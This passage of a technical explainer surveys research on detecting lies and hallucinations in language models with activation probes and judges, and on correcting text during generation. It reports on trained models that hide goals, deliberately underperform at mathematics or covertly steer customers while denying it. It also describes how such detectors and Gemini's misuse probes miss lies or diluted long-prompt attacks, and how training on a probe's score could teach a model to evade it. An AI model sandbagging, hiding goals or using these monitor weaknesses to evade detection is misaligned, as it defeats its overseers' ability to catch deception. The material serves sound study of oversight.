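Since this procedure also trains the chain of thought, a model might write about a belief that doesn't affect its other behaviour. The researchers checked some of the organisms on tasks unlike those in the training data, such as the French translation. The gender organisms used the intended gender in 60% of cases on the older Qwen and 78% on the newer one. The mathematics organisms wrote about underperforming in response to 94% of new problems, including some disguised as interview puzzles. By comparison, an earlier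 organism trained to treat users as women still assumed they were men 23% of the time.

The researchers then asked the organisms directly about their hidden behaviour. As a control, they also asked about behaviours the organisms did not have. For example, they asked the gender organisms about the user's hair colour. The table gives median scores for the three detectors that don't read the chain of thought.

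| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The instruction-pair probe's AUC of 0.75 means that it scored a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer 75% of the time, but its threshold was in the wrong place. A misplaced threshold can bring balanced accuracy close to chance, which is 0.5. For example, a detector that flags 5% of lies and 1% of honest answers has a balanced accuracy of (0.05 + 0.99)/2 = 0.52. A better threshold would recover some of the lost accuracy, but finding one would require examples of the lies in question.

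The drop has different causes for different detectors. Cooney and colleagues also gave the gender instructions as a prompt to a Qwen model that had not been trained to tell this lie. The Did-You-Lie probe then had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so training the lie into the model probably made it harder for this probe to detect. The instruction-pair probe and the unrelated questions were near chance even with the prompt, so they seem unable to detect this kind of lie whether it is prompted or trained.

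The judge kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies, but it had an advantage because it reads the chain of thought, and the researchers had selected training examples in which the chain of thought revealed the model's belief. The result shows that a judge can use such evidence when it is there, but not how well it would do on a model that lies without writing about it.

### A weak hope and a strong one

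Cooney and colleagues judge these results against two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that detectors can be one auditing tool among several, useful even if they respond to something that only correlates with lying. The strong hope is that they can support confident claims about what a model believes, for example that there is at least a 95% chance that it does not believe it has a particular goal.

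It may be reasonable to settle for the weak hope, because harmful behaviour matters whatever the model believes, and a model might have a harmful goal without being aware enough of it to report it honestly. However, a single harmful act may be hard to tell from an unlikely accident. Evidence that the model also had a harmful goal would be a stronger reason to expect it to try again. The researchers think the most dangerous models may need to keep track of such a goal across many conversations to avoid being caught. A detector of beliefs could then look for that goal.

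They conclude that the strong hope is well out of reach but the weak one remains plausible. A detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.65 might help an investigator decide where to look next, but it would be a poor basis for telling a user that a chatbot has lied.

### What a probe may be tracking instead

A model that lies when prompted is usually also following instructions, so a probe may respond to obedience, or to how likely a reply is, instead of to dishonesty. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), researchers had models answer questions as characters who reject established facts, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected true answers from the ordinary assistant. They count the characters' false answers as lies because they contradict the assistant's default answers and expose the user to the same false content. Smith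 and colleagues would consider many of these cases ambiguous.

Most earlier probes did well at first, with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But every false answer followed a character prompt and every true one followed the ordinary prompt, so a probe could succeed by telling the prompts apart. When the researchers placed both kinds of answer after the same character prompt, the instruction-pair probe's AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.44 and the Did-You-Lie probe's fell from 0.90 to 0.33, both worse than guessing.

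Another test asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. One answer gave the right number in round brackets, which broke the instruction, and the other gave a wrong number in square brackets. All but one of the earlier probes had an AUC below 0.4 on questions like this, so they tended to rate the correct answer as more likely to be false because it broke the instruction. The exception did badly on most of the other tests.

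*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) explains how such confusion can arise. If every training example calls for a truthful answer, the true answer is always the expected one, so a probe that has learned to recognise either will fit the data equally well. The two kinds of probe give different results only when a task calls for a lie. At the drug company, the prompt calls for the packaging story, so a probe that recognises the expected answer would fail to flag the lie.

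Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on facts and on questions with prompts that instruct the model to answer wrongly. It scored 0.976 when both answers followed the character prompt. This shows that better training data can remove one false association, although others may remain. On Gemma 4, the Did-You-Lie probe did almost perfectly on the tests for obedience, likelihood and a character's private beliefs, but scored only 0.17 on the characters' answers under a shared prompt. The researchers had not found the cause of that low score.

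### A larger and more varied training set

Hollinsworth and colleagues obtained much better results on trained lies. They collected 163,016 conversations of 28 kinds, half with a knowing falsehood and half without. The conversation or common knowledge reveals nearly all of the falsehoods, so the researchers could label the conversations without investigating each model's beliefs. They then tested whether probes trained on this data could detect lies that the text doesn't reveal.

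Their most elaborate probe reads six layers and all the tokens of the last exchange. After the model's reply, the researchers add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and answer it "Yes" in one copy and "No" in another. They subtract one copy's probe score from the other's to get the final score, which removes any tendency to score a whole topic or conversation high.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probe on eight organisms built on the newer Qwen, seven of them from the Institute. The AUC was 0.90 to above 0.99 on five, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender organisms, and 0.63 on the one that fails at mathematics. The Institute's medians of 0.62 to 0.75 are the closest comparison, but Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies that a chain-of-thought monitor had flagged and honest denials that it had not flagged. The probe did not receive the chain of thought.

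Asking the model whether it had lied worked about as well as the probe. The researchers compared the probability of an answer admitting the lie with the probability of a denial, and this comparison had a median AUC of 0.91, the same as the probe's. So most of the improvement may not require activations. But asking works only if the model can report accurately on itself. Cooney and colleagues found that an unmodified Llama 3.3 70B confessed to hidden behaviours it didn't have on 17.5% to 20% of questions, compared with 0% to 2.5% for two Qwen models.

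Hollinsworth and colleagues' eighth organism shows how the same model could lie to one user and be mistaken with another. It steers enterprise customers' questions about computer chips towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, but behaves normally with free users. It denies the goal to both groups. At a false positive rate of 2%, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers but 2% of those to free users. The researchers suggest that the model doesn't "believe" it has the goal when serving a free user, which would make that denial an honest mistake. The training supports this reading, since it kept the model's behaviour with free users close to the original. But the low rate could also mean that the probe missed real lies.

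The mathematics organism raises the same doubt. When the conversation included an example of the model failing on purpose, the detector's AUC on its denials rose from 0.63 to 0.93. Perhaps the model represents the goal while doing mathematics but not when someone asks about the goal in general terms.

None of the organism tests compares lies with ordinary factual mistakes. Their honest cases are true denials, while the Institute's trivia test and the test with characters kept only questions that the model could answer correctly. A different experiment by Hollinsworth and colleagues comes closer. They kept multiple-choice questions on which a model gave the same answer ten times out of ten, then added a hint that could make it switch. A final answer counted as honest if it matched the earlier one, even if both were wrong. For Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, both the probe and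 the model's own report were nearly perfect. But the added question asked whether the model would have given the same answer without the answer key. A detector could therefore succeed by recognising that the model had used the hint, so the results are weak evidence about lies that don't involve one.

### Which detectors can score an unfinished reply

Most of these methods are unsuitable for streaming because they need the complete reply.

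| Detector | What it reads | Earliest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | Activations at each token of the reply | During the reply |
| Chain-of-thought judge | The reasoning and, in the Institute's tests, the reply | Before the reply, if adapted to read only the reasoning |
| Probe by von Klinski and colleagues | Activations at the token that ends the reply | After the reply |
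| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations at the answer to a follow-up question | After the reply and the model's answer |
| Probe by Hollinsworth and colleagues | Activations across the last exchange, with a follow-up question | After the reply and two inserted answers |
| Unrelated questions | Token probabilities for 50 further answers | After the reply and 50 questions |

The instruction-pair probe can score each token as it arrives, but the Institute tested the average over the finished reply. One lie has little effect on the average of a long answer. If 20 tokens of a 600-token answer score 0.9 and the rest score 0.1, the average is only

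(20 × 0.9 + 580 × 0.1)/600 ≈ 0.13

An average over the latest 20 tokens would make the lie stand out. But short averages vary more than long ones, so a service would need to set a new threshold and measure recall and false alarms again.

A judge could read the chain of thought before the first word of the reply appears. In the French model's case, the judge would find the decision to deny knowing the user's gender in time to stop the denial. The service would have to delay the reply until the judge finished, and the judge would miss any lie the model planned only while writing the reply.

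A service could also ask follow-up questions while the model is still writing its reply. After each sentence, it could copy the conversation, ask the copy whether the last sentence was a lie, and let the original continue if the score was low. A 30-sentence reply would need 30 extra questions. The Institute trained and tested its Did-You-Lie probe on complete replies, so its results don't show whether the probe would work on an unfinished one.

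## What would it take to stop a falsehood during generation?

A detector that can score unfinished text doesn't stop anything by itself. To keep a false citation off the screen, a service needs a signal that arrives before it releases the words, a threshold that turns the signal into a yes or no, an action to take, and something acceptable to show instead. Together they form a loop:

```
held = empty list
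repeat until the answer ends:
    write the next token and add it to held
    run the model on that token and score its activations
    if the score is above the threshold:
        act (decline, rewind, look it up, ...)
        replace the held tokens with acceptable text
    else if held has more than 10 tokens:
        show the oldest token and remove it from held
show the tokens left in held
```

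Scoring adds little work because the model already runs on each token to produce the next one. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) reports probe times of 1.3 to 6.7 milliseconds, compared with 4.3 seconds to generate an answer. Total time rose by only the probe time, so these figures seem to cover one probe run per answer. During generation, the probe would run on every token. At 60 tokens a second, each token takes about 17 milliseconds, so the slowest of these probes would delay the text unless it ran in parallel with the next forward pass.

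### Why the text has to lag behind the model

Some errors become detectable only at their last token. In the "born in 2002" example from Obeso and colleagues, the probe may give a high score only to "02". If the service shows each token immediately, the user has already seen "born in 20" by then. Stopping there would leave the sentence incomplete, and the score doesn't provide the correct year to finish it. The service must therefore hold back the earlier tokens until the last one is scored.

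Holding back 10 tokens at 60 tokens a second delays each word by

10/60 ≈ 0.17 seconds.

The delay doesn't build up, so the last word is also only 0.17 seconds late. Suppose the false citation in the running example occupies tokens 141 to 150. The model finishes it after 2.5 seconds and scores its last token one pass later, before any of the ten tokens has reached the screen. Gating the whole answer meant a wait of 15 seconds.

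A lag of ten tokens is too short for some entities. A lag of 13 would cover nine in ten of the entities that Obeso and colleagues measured. The second probe that Prasad and colleagues use reads a whole entity at once, so it also has to wait for the entity to end.

A service may need to delay its output longer to correct an error than to detect it. If the screen already shows "The leading authority on this point is", removing the citation leaves the sentence incomplete. To be able to rewrite the sentence from the beginning, the service has to hold back the whole sentence until it has been checked. For a 30-token sentence, that takes half a second, which most readers would probably tolerate.

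### Declining to answer

The simplest action is to stop and write "I don't know". Obeso and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, using their probes with adapters and a strong penalty for drift. Their system abandoned an answer as soon as any token's score passed a set threshold. Without monitoring, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got less than 30% of those right. With a threshold of 0.5, it attempted 19% and got 50% of those right.

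The higher accuracy doesn't show how many right answers the system discarded. Multiplying each attempt rate by the accuracy gives the following numbers per 1,000 questions.

| Model | Right answers without monitoring | Right answers with monitoring | Wrong answers without monitoring | Wrong answers with monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 212 | 96 | 549 | 95 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 55 | 29 | 240 | 47 |
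| Gemma-2-9B | 54 | 21 | 544 | 71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 11 | 81 | 11 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 44 | 13 | 750 | 99 |

Monitoring removed 80% to 87% of the wrong answers, but also 46% to 71% of the right ones. For the largest model, it removed 454 wrong answers and 116 right ones. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good, as an invented judgment in a court filing surely does. But these models were wrong on most of the questions they attempted. When a model is usually right, there are fewer errors to remove and more right answers to lose.

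A SimpleQA answer contains one fact, so little else is lost when the system abandons it. But if a long answer contains 40 sound entities and the threshold flags one sound entity in ten, the chance of no false alarms is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%, assuming they are independent. A service that writes long answers would therefore have to drop a clause or a sentence rather than the whole answer.

### Rewinding and sampling again

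A service can also delete the doubtful words and have the model write them again. *Steering When Necessary* (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, 2025) combines this with activation steering, which changes a model's activations during generation. After each token, the system reads 24 of the model's attention heads, the units within each layer that gather information from earlier tokens. Probes on these heads estimate the probability that the answer is going wrong. If the average estimate passes a threshold, the system deletes the last 10 tokens and regenerates them, pushing the activations in a direction associated with true answers.

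The test ran Llama-2-7B-chat on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't do well by evading every question. The model scored 66.5 with no intervention and 80.6 with rewinding and steering. When the system steered from the point of detection without rewinding, the score fell to 62.1, below the score with no intervention. By then the false words were already part of the text that the model was continuing. Rewinding and steering raised truthful answers from 67% to 94% but lowered informative ones from 99.5% to 86%.

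Rewinding 10 tokens fits the lag in the loop, so the reader need never see the first attempt.

Sampling again without steering helps only if the model sometimes gets the answer right, as models did on some of the questions Orgad and colleagues studied. A model with no record of a supporting judgment will invent another number.

In such cases, more attempts make things worse. Suppose the detector catches 70% of inventions and the model produces nothing but inventions. The first attempt gets through 30% of the time. If the service allows five attempts, and the detector's misses are independent, the chance that one gets through is

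1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83.

Rewinding and regenerating until the detector raises no flag can eventually produce a falsehood that the detector misses. A service that rewinds therefore needs to decline to answer after a few failed attempts.

### Asking the model to reconsider

A service can add a note of doubt and let the model continue, instead of deleting anything. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) tested this on mathematics with four open models of 7 to 15 billion parameters. The models rated their confidence after every step of a solution, and Claude Opus 5.5 located the first mistake in each faulty solution.

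The models' own confidence ratings were almost useless for detecting mistakes. At the first mistake, average confidence was still between 95% and 99.9%. When Theron compared steps at the same position in a solution, the ratings separated faulty steps from sound ones with an AUC of only 0.50 to 0.56.

Theron then replaced the rating at the mistake and had the model continue. A rating of 10% led to a corrected answer 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more often than a rating of 95%, depending on the model. So the models could often repair a mistake once they had an outside signal of where it was. But putting the low rating on a correct step lowered the share of problems solved by up to 22.8 points, because the models abandoned sound reasoning.

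Whether such notes help overall depends on how often the detector's flags are right. If a justified flag gains g points, an unjustified one loses l points, and a share p of flags are justified, the notes help when

p × g > (1 − p) × l, or p > l/(g + l).

Pairing the largest loss with the largest gain gives a minimum p of about 50%, and pairing it with the smallest gain gives 86%. This range is rough because the gains and losses may come from different models. Still, a detector whose flags are wrong one time in three could easily do more harm than good.

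### Looking it up or marking the words

When a probe's score suggests that a judgment is invented, a search can settle the question. Searching for every claim is expensive, but a probe can reduce the cost by selecting which claims to look up. In tests by Prasad and colleagues, answers contained about 59 checkable claims, and the probes flagged about six. At the price they quote for Gemini's web search, $35 per thousand requests, searching once per claim would cost about $2.07 an answer, and searching once per flag would cost about 21 cents. But searching only for flagged claims would leave unchecked the 44% of false claims that the probes missed.

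The answer also has to pause while the search runs, and the model could have written 60 tokens in each second of waiting. The service can instead send a flagged passage to a stronger model. This may be quicker, but the stronger model can't confirm a judgment it has never encountered. Prasad and colleagues suggest calling a more expensive checker when a probe is unsure.

Marking doubtful words requires no replacement text. Obeso and colleagues show a legal answer with yellow highlights that start at a probe score of 0.4 and become stronger as the score rises. One of the marked phrases, "at his residence in San Diego", is an invented detail that contains no single false name. A service can use a lower threshold for highlighting than for deletion because readers can quickly check a wrongly highlighted fact but never see a wrongly deleted one. However, the reader still sees the falsehood and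 has to decide what to do about it. Highlights also have no effect in software that submits a court filing unless its developer has written code to handle them.

### Steering towards the truth

A probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, so one natural idea is to push the model along it. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, trained a probe on each attention head of LLaMA-7B to separate true answers from false ones. They kept the heads whose probes did best and changed the output of each one at every token:

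new output = output + α × σ × θ

Here θ is the head's direction towards true answers, σ is how much activations normally vary along that direction, and α sets the strength of the shift. On Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, the method raised truthfulness on TruthfulQA from 32.5% to 65.1%. Raising α made answers more truthful but less helpful, since a model can avoid falsehoods by replying "I have no comment".

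This method has no threshold, so it steers every answer, including those that were already right. *FACTCHECKMATE* (Alnuhait, Kirtane et al., 2024) added a detector that runs before the model generates its first token. A small network reads the model's activations over the question and predicts whether the answer will be wrong. Its predictions were right about 70% of the time on average. If an error seems likely, a second network adjusts the activations at the last token of the prompt. It was trained to move them towards the values they have when the correct answer follows the question.

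The abstract describes the resulting answers as 34.4% more factual, but the researchers measured how often GPT-4o preferred the answer with or without the adjustment. The 34.4 is the average difference between the two win rates. The reported overhead of 3.16 seconds is for a run of 400 prompts, or about 8 milliseconds per prompt.

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, found instead that steering did not correct wrong answers. They asked seven models (117 million to 7 billion parameters) 500 trivia questions each and trained probes to predict wrong answers. They then computed the average difference between activations for right and wrong answers and added it to the model's activations just before the first answer token. They tried six strengths, covering both directions. None of the 42 combinations of model and strength corrected any wrong answers.

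Detection was also weak. The probes' AUC before the first token was 0.60 to 0.66 in the four models with more than a billion parameters. Token confidence, the probability a model assigned to its own answer, was a better detector than the probe in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. The largest gap, for Pythia-6.9B, is 0.157 in the abstract, but the results table lists AUCs of 0.761 for token confidence and 0.660 for the probe, a gap of 0.101. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gap is 0.087 in the text and 0.081 in the table. The probe's remaining advantage is that it can be used before the model begins to answer, when token confidence is not yet available.

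The steering result comes from a narrow test. Roy and colleagues steered one layer at one position, while Li and colleagues steered many heads at every token. The models tested, GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5, are also old and small by the standards of late 2026. The exact zero is odd too, because Roy and colleagues report it even when the models sampled their answers instead of always choosing the most likely token. Sampling again should turn a few wrong answers right by chance. A fault in the set-up could explain the zero as well as a failure of steering could.

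The difference in questions may matter more than the difference in method. TruthfulQA's questions are about misconceptions, and a model that repeats one may also have learned the correct answer. Steering can then make the model more likely to give that answer. If the model never learned the answer, such as an obscure piece of trivia or the number of a judgment, steering can at best make it decline to answer. Ferrando and colleagues achieved this by adding their "unknown" direction to a chat model.

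### Writing the correction into the answer

Prasad and colleagues tested a system that corrects an answer while the model is writing it. When the hallucination probe's score for a claim reaches 0.7, the system opens a separate conversation, tells the model that a grader has flagged the claim, and asks it to maintain, retract or correct the claim. In the best-performing version, the model drafts 32 replies. The system finds the most common of the three choices, then uses further probes to pick the best reply of that kind. It inserts this reply after the claim, and the model continues from there. The false claim stays in the answer, followed by something like "actually, let me check that" and a correction.

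The researchers also trained the model to write better corrections. They report a 58% reduction in hallucinations, which the following averages reproduce.

| Claims per answer | Average |
|---|---|
| False claims by the original model | 17.5 |
| False claims by the trained model, with corrections inserted | 9.6 |
| False claims that it then fixed or retracted | 3.1 |
| True claims that it wrongly "corrected" or retracted | 0.9 |

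The calculation treats repaired claims as no longer false and damaged ones as new errors:

1 − (9.6 − 3.1 + 0.9)/17.5 ≈ 0.58

But the reader still sees all 9.6 false claims, including those followed by a correction. The number of false claims on the page fell by 45%. Training alone accounted for 10 of those 45 points, and inserting corrections accounted for the other 35 by making the rest of the answer more accurate. Only the remaining 13 points of the total reduction came from the repairs themselves. Even the untrained model made about 31% fewer errors, counted in the same way, with the probes and inserted corrections.

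A service that held its text back could delete the false claim and show users only the correction. It could keep both in the text the model reads, so that later sentences might still benefit. Users would wait longer, though. In training, these replies averaged about 180 tokens, which take 3 seconds to generate at the speed in the running example, so six of them would add 18 seconds to an answer.

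False alarms became more harmful after training. When the probes wrongly flagged a true claim, the original model left it unchanged 29% to 44% of the time. The trained model almost never did, because training had not rewarded it for keeping a claim.

In about 3% of answers, the corrections derailed the rest of the response. One question was about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real case. The model correctly withdrew a claim about a raid on a logging operation, but later wrote that it was not familiar with any case of that name. It spent the rest of the answer discussing the case and then retracting what it had written.

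### Training on a detector's score

Prasad and colleagues used probes as the reward in that training. The model drafted many corrections and retractions, two probes estimated whether each was sound, and training made high-scoring drafts more likely. Scoring with probes cost about $3,800 over the first 300 steps. The researchers estimate that scoring with Gemini would have cost at least $344,000 in web searches alone.

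A well-known worry is that a model trained on a detector's score will learn to score well without producing better text. It might change its activations so that the probe gives a good score while the text stays as bad as before, or it might write text that scores well without being true. The first outcome would be especially dangerous with a lie detector, because the model could keep lying after the probe could no longer detect it.

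Prasad and colleagues reply that they ran the reward probes on the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the drafts. The model in training could therefore affect its score only by changing what it wrote. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model, and checks that the text was readable and specific, made it harder to raise the score with nonsense.

Their results support this reply, at least for the amount of training they did. Gemini, using web search, judged that the model's first attempt fixed or retracted 52% of the errors the probes had caught, up from 17% before training. The reward probes also worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's. The probe that detects false claims caught about 61% when the system left its text unchanged, compared with 62% before. But that probe selected the claims the model had to reconsider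 and did not provide the reward, so this result is weaker evidence about what would happen if it were used as a reward.

Gemini also supplied the labels used to train the probes. If the model had learned to exploit a mistake that Gemini makes consistently, the evaluation could have missed it, although the researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand. They accept that more training might change the outcome. On Goodfire's website, Prasad and colleagues call the result "only a first data point".

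A less accurate judge did lead to worse behaviour. In an earlier version of the project, the researchers rewarded the model using a language model's written scores instead of probes, and the model invented more than before. The researchers attribute this to the judge being poor at telling good corrections from bad ones.

An accurate detector is not necessarily a safe reward either. For their Stanford course project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on arithmetic puzzles. A linear probe could identify the model's correct solutions almost perfectly, but performance collapsed when they added the probe's score to the reward. They argue that the training design determines whether such a probe is safe to use, which would explain how the same idea could work for Goodfire and fail here.

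## What does it take to run an activation monitor in a live service?

A live service can use the probes and steering methods described so far only if it has access to the model's activations, which customers of a closed model's API normally don't have.

Renting an open model from a hosting company usually doesn't give access to its activations either, because the host's interface returns only text and perhaps token probabilities. A law firm that wants to monitor activations has to run the open model itself or persuade the host to run a probe for it. A probe's score is one number per token, so a host could return it alongside the text, much as some already return token probabilities. If neither option is possible, the firm can have a second, open model read the text, as described earlier.

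For an operator with access to the model's activations, running the probe takes almost no computation. Most of the effort and resources go into changing the serving software, collecting and storing activations, and keeping the probe accurate on inputs unlike its training data.

### Getting the activations out

Serving software normally returns tokens and overwrites a layer's activations soon after the next layers have used them. To run a probe, the operator adds a step that multiplies the chosen layer's activations by the probe's weights and sends the score to the code that releases text. This takes a few lines of code in research software, which can call an extra function after any layer. Production software often fixes the sequence of chip operations in advance to save time, so the operator has to build the probe into that sequence.

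Servers also process many users' tokens in batches. If 64 people are waiting for their next token, one forward pass handles all of them, and the chosen layer produces a table with 64 rows, which the probe can score in a single multiplication. But conversations start and finish between passes, so the row that held the lawyer's answer may later hold someone else's. The software has to track which row belongs to which answer to avoid stopping the wrong one. Acting on a score is harder still, because rewinding the lawyer's answer by 10 tokens means deleting the stored attention data for those tokens while the other 63 answers continue.

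A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes if each parameter is a 16-bit number, so operators usually split it across several chips. Some give each chip different layers, and the score then has to travel from the chip with the probe's layer to the code that releases text. Others split every layer, which can leave each chip with only part of an activation vector. In that case each chip multiplies its own part by the matching weights, and the results add up to the full product:

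w·h = w₁·h₁ + w₂·h₂ + w₃·h₃ + …

Each chip sends one number per token instead of thousands.

Many services speed up generation by having a small model draft several tokens, which the large model then checks in one forward pass. If the small model drafts five tokens and the large one accepts three, the pass has still produced activations for all five. The monitor has to discard the scores of the two rejected tokens, or it may flag words that never entered the answer. Drafting also lets the monitor score tokens sooner. Normally, it can score a token only in the pass after the model samples it, when the model reads that token as input. The large model reads drafted tokens in the same pass that accepts them, so their scores are ready at once.

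Caching can leave a probe without the activations it needs. If many requests begin with the same long document, a service may process it once and reuse the stored results. Later requests skip the forward pass over the document, so a probe that covers the whole prompt works only if the service has also saved the probe's earlier scores for the document.

### Sixteen thousand operations, sixteen kilobytes

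Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model has activation vectors of 8,192 numbers. Producing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, and a linear probe needs one of each for every number in the vector:

model: 2 × 70 billion = 140 billion operations per token

probe: 2 × 8,192 ≈ 16,000 operations per token

The probe adds one operation for about every 8.5 million that the model already performs. Even a thousand probes would add only about 0.01%.

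Storing activations is much more resource-intensive than scoring them. At two bytes per number, one layer's vector for one token takes 16 kilobytes, while the token's text takes about four bytes.

| Amount of text | Size of the text | Activations from one layer |
|---|---|---|
| One 600-token answer | 2.4 kilobytes | 9.8 megabytes |
| One million tokens | 4 megabytes | 16 gigabytes |
| One million 600-token answers | 2.4 gigabytes | 9.8 terabytes |

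A live monitor can score each activation vector and then discard it, so routine operation doesn't require storing activations. Operators do need activations to train a probe and to find out why it made a mistake. They can save the activations, or save only the text and recompute them later, which requires another forward pass over all of the text. This need recurs because a probe fits one version of a model. Operators have to test the probe again after an update, and train a new one for a new model with a different internal structure.

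Larger models and more ambitious tools require more storage and collection time. Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes collecting activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a large open model, to train a sparse autoencoder. One layer's activations for 3 billion tokens filled about 33 terabytes after compression, or 11 kilobytes per token. At 100 tokens a second, collecting them would have taken about a year. A probe needs far less data than an autoencoder, but someone has to label it.

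### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that a Google DeepMind team designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations from a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash while it processes the user's prompt, and don't check its answers. The findings informed the probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini.

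Each probe must reduce a whole prompt to one score. In the formulas below, n is the number of tokens and x is the activation vector of one token. The more complex designs first pass x through a small neural network, whose output is y.

| Design | Score for the prompt |
|---|---|
| Linear, mean | (1/n) × Σ w·x |
| Small network, mean | (1/n) × Σ network(x) |
| Linear, moving average | highest E, where E = 0.5 × (w·x) + 0.5 × (previous E) |
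| Attention | Σ over heads [ Σ e^(q·y) (v·y) / Σ e^(q·y) ] |
| MultiMax | Σ over heads [ highest v·y ] |
| Rolling attention | highest attention-weighted average over any 10 tokens in a row |

Each head in an attention probe has two learned vectors, q and v. The product v·y is a token's contribution to the score, and q·y determines the weight of that contribution. An attention probe can therefore learn to ignore most of a prompt, whereas a mean gives every token equal weight.

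The researchers also used AlphaEvolve to search for designs. This Google system uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. Starting from an attention probe, it tested about 2,500 designs and independently arrived at variations on MultiMax. The final design uses both the highest and the lowest value across the prompt.

### Why long inputs defeat a probe trained on short ones

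Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones, which they made by surrounding a request with software code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
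| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear, moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Rolling attention | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| AlphaEvolve's final design | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The mean fails because the attack is a tiny part of the prompt. The attention probe fails for the same reason, although less obviously. Suppose an attack takes up 100 tokens, and the probe has learned to give each of them e⁵ ≈ 148 times the weight of an ordinary token. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the attack gets

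100 × 148 / (100 × 148 + 900) ≈ 94%

of the total weight. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it gets 1.6%. Kramár and colleagues say at one point that attention probes flag too many long prompts, but their results show the opposite: no false alarms and 88% of attacks missed.

Designs that take the highest score avoid this dilution, but every extra token adds another chance of a stray high score. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of passing the threshold, independently of the others, a 1,000-token prompt would raise a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. One MultiMax variant, trained with attention weights but run with maximums, missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts.

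The rolling attention probe is a compromise that averages over only 10 tokens at a time, so ordinary text elsewhere in the prompt cannot dilute the attack. A single stray token usually has less effect than in MultiMax, because the probe averages it with its neighbours.

Adding long prompts to the training data also fixes the problem, but in these experiments training then took 22 times the computing resources. For a model with vectors of 8,192 numbers, one million-token prompt produces 16 gigabytes of activations from a single layer. A training set of such prompts does not fit in the chips' memory, so the software has to keep moving data in and out. With only short prompts, the researchers could save the activations to disk once and test new designs quickly. They trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that performed best on validation data.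 This reduced the error by 0.8 percentage points on average, but the choice of design mattered much more. The typical linear mean probe had an error of 6.4%, compared with 2.5% for the best design.

These errors are weighted averages over all the tests. A false alarm on an ordinary prompt counts ten times as much as a missed attack, and a false alarm on a harmless question about cybersecurity counts less than half as much as a missed attack. The attention probe trained on long prompts had an error of 2.38%. Without training on long prompts, AlphaEvolve's design had an error of 2.53% and the rolling attention probe 2.64%, so the better designs nearly matched it with much less training compute.

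### Probes against language models

The alternative to a probe is a language model that reads each prompt and judges it. The researchers estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The best probes were nearly as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had errors of 2.04% and 2.21% as judges, and more accurate than the small Flash Lite model, which had an error of 3.71%.

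The paper states that one version of the rolling probe outperforms all the language models, but in its main results that version scored 2.50%, behind both Flash and Pro. The ranking depends on how heavily missed attacks count. When the researchers counted them one-fifth as heavily, the rolling attention probe scored 0.88%, ahead of Pro at 0.94% and Flash at 1.32%. Differences this small may also be due to chance, since many of the margins of error are wide.

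Kramár and colleagues then combined the two methods in a cascade, with a lower threshold τ₁ and an upper threshold τ₂:

- If the probe's score is at or below τ₁, let the prompt through.
- If the score is at or above τ₂, flag the prompt.
- If the score is in between, ask the language model.

The procedure for choosing the thresholds sorts the prompts by probe score and starts by sending all of them to the language model. It then reassigns prompts to the probe, working inward from both ends of the list. Each reassignment saves a call to the language model and changes the error by the difference between the probe's mistakes and the language model's. The probe is usually right at the extremes, so the first reassignments add little or no error. The two ends don't affect each other, so at each step the procedure can choose the end with the better trade-off between calls saved and error added.

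Their best cascade sent 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. A cascade can beat its more accurate member if the two make different mistakes. Suppose the language model would get 20 of 1,000 prompts wrong and the probe 26, but 22 of the probe's mistakes are among the 80 prompts with middling scores. If the language model gets 5 of those 80 wrong, the cascade makes

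4 + 5 = 9

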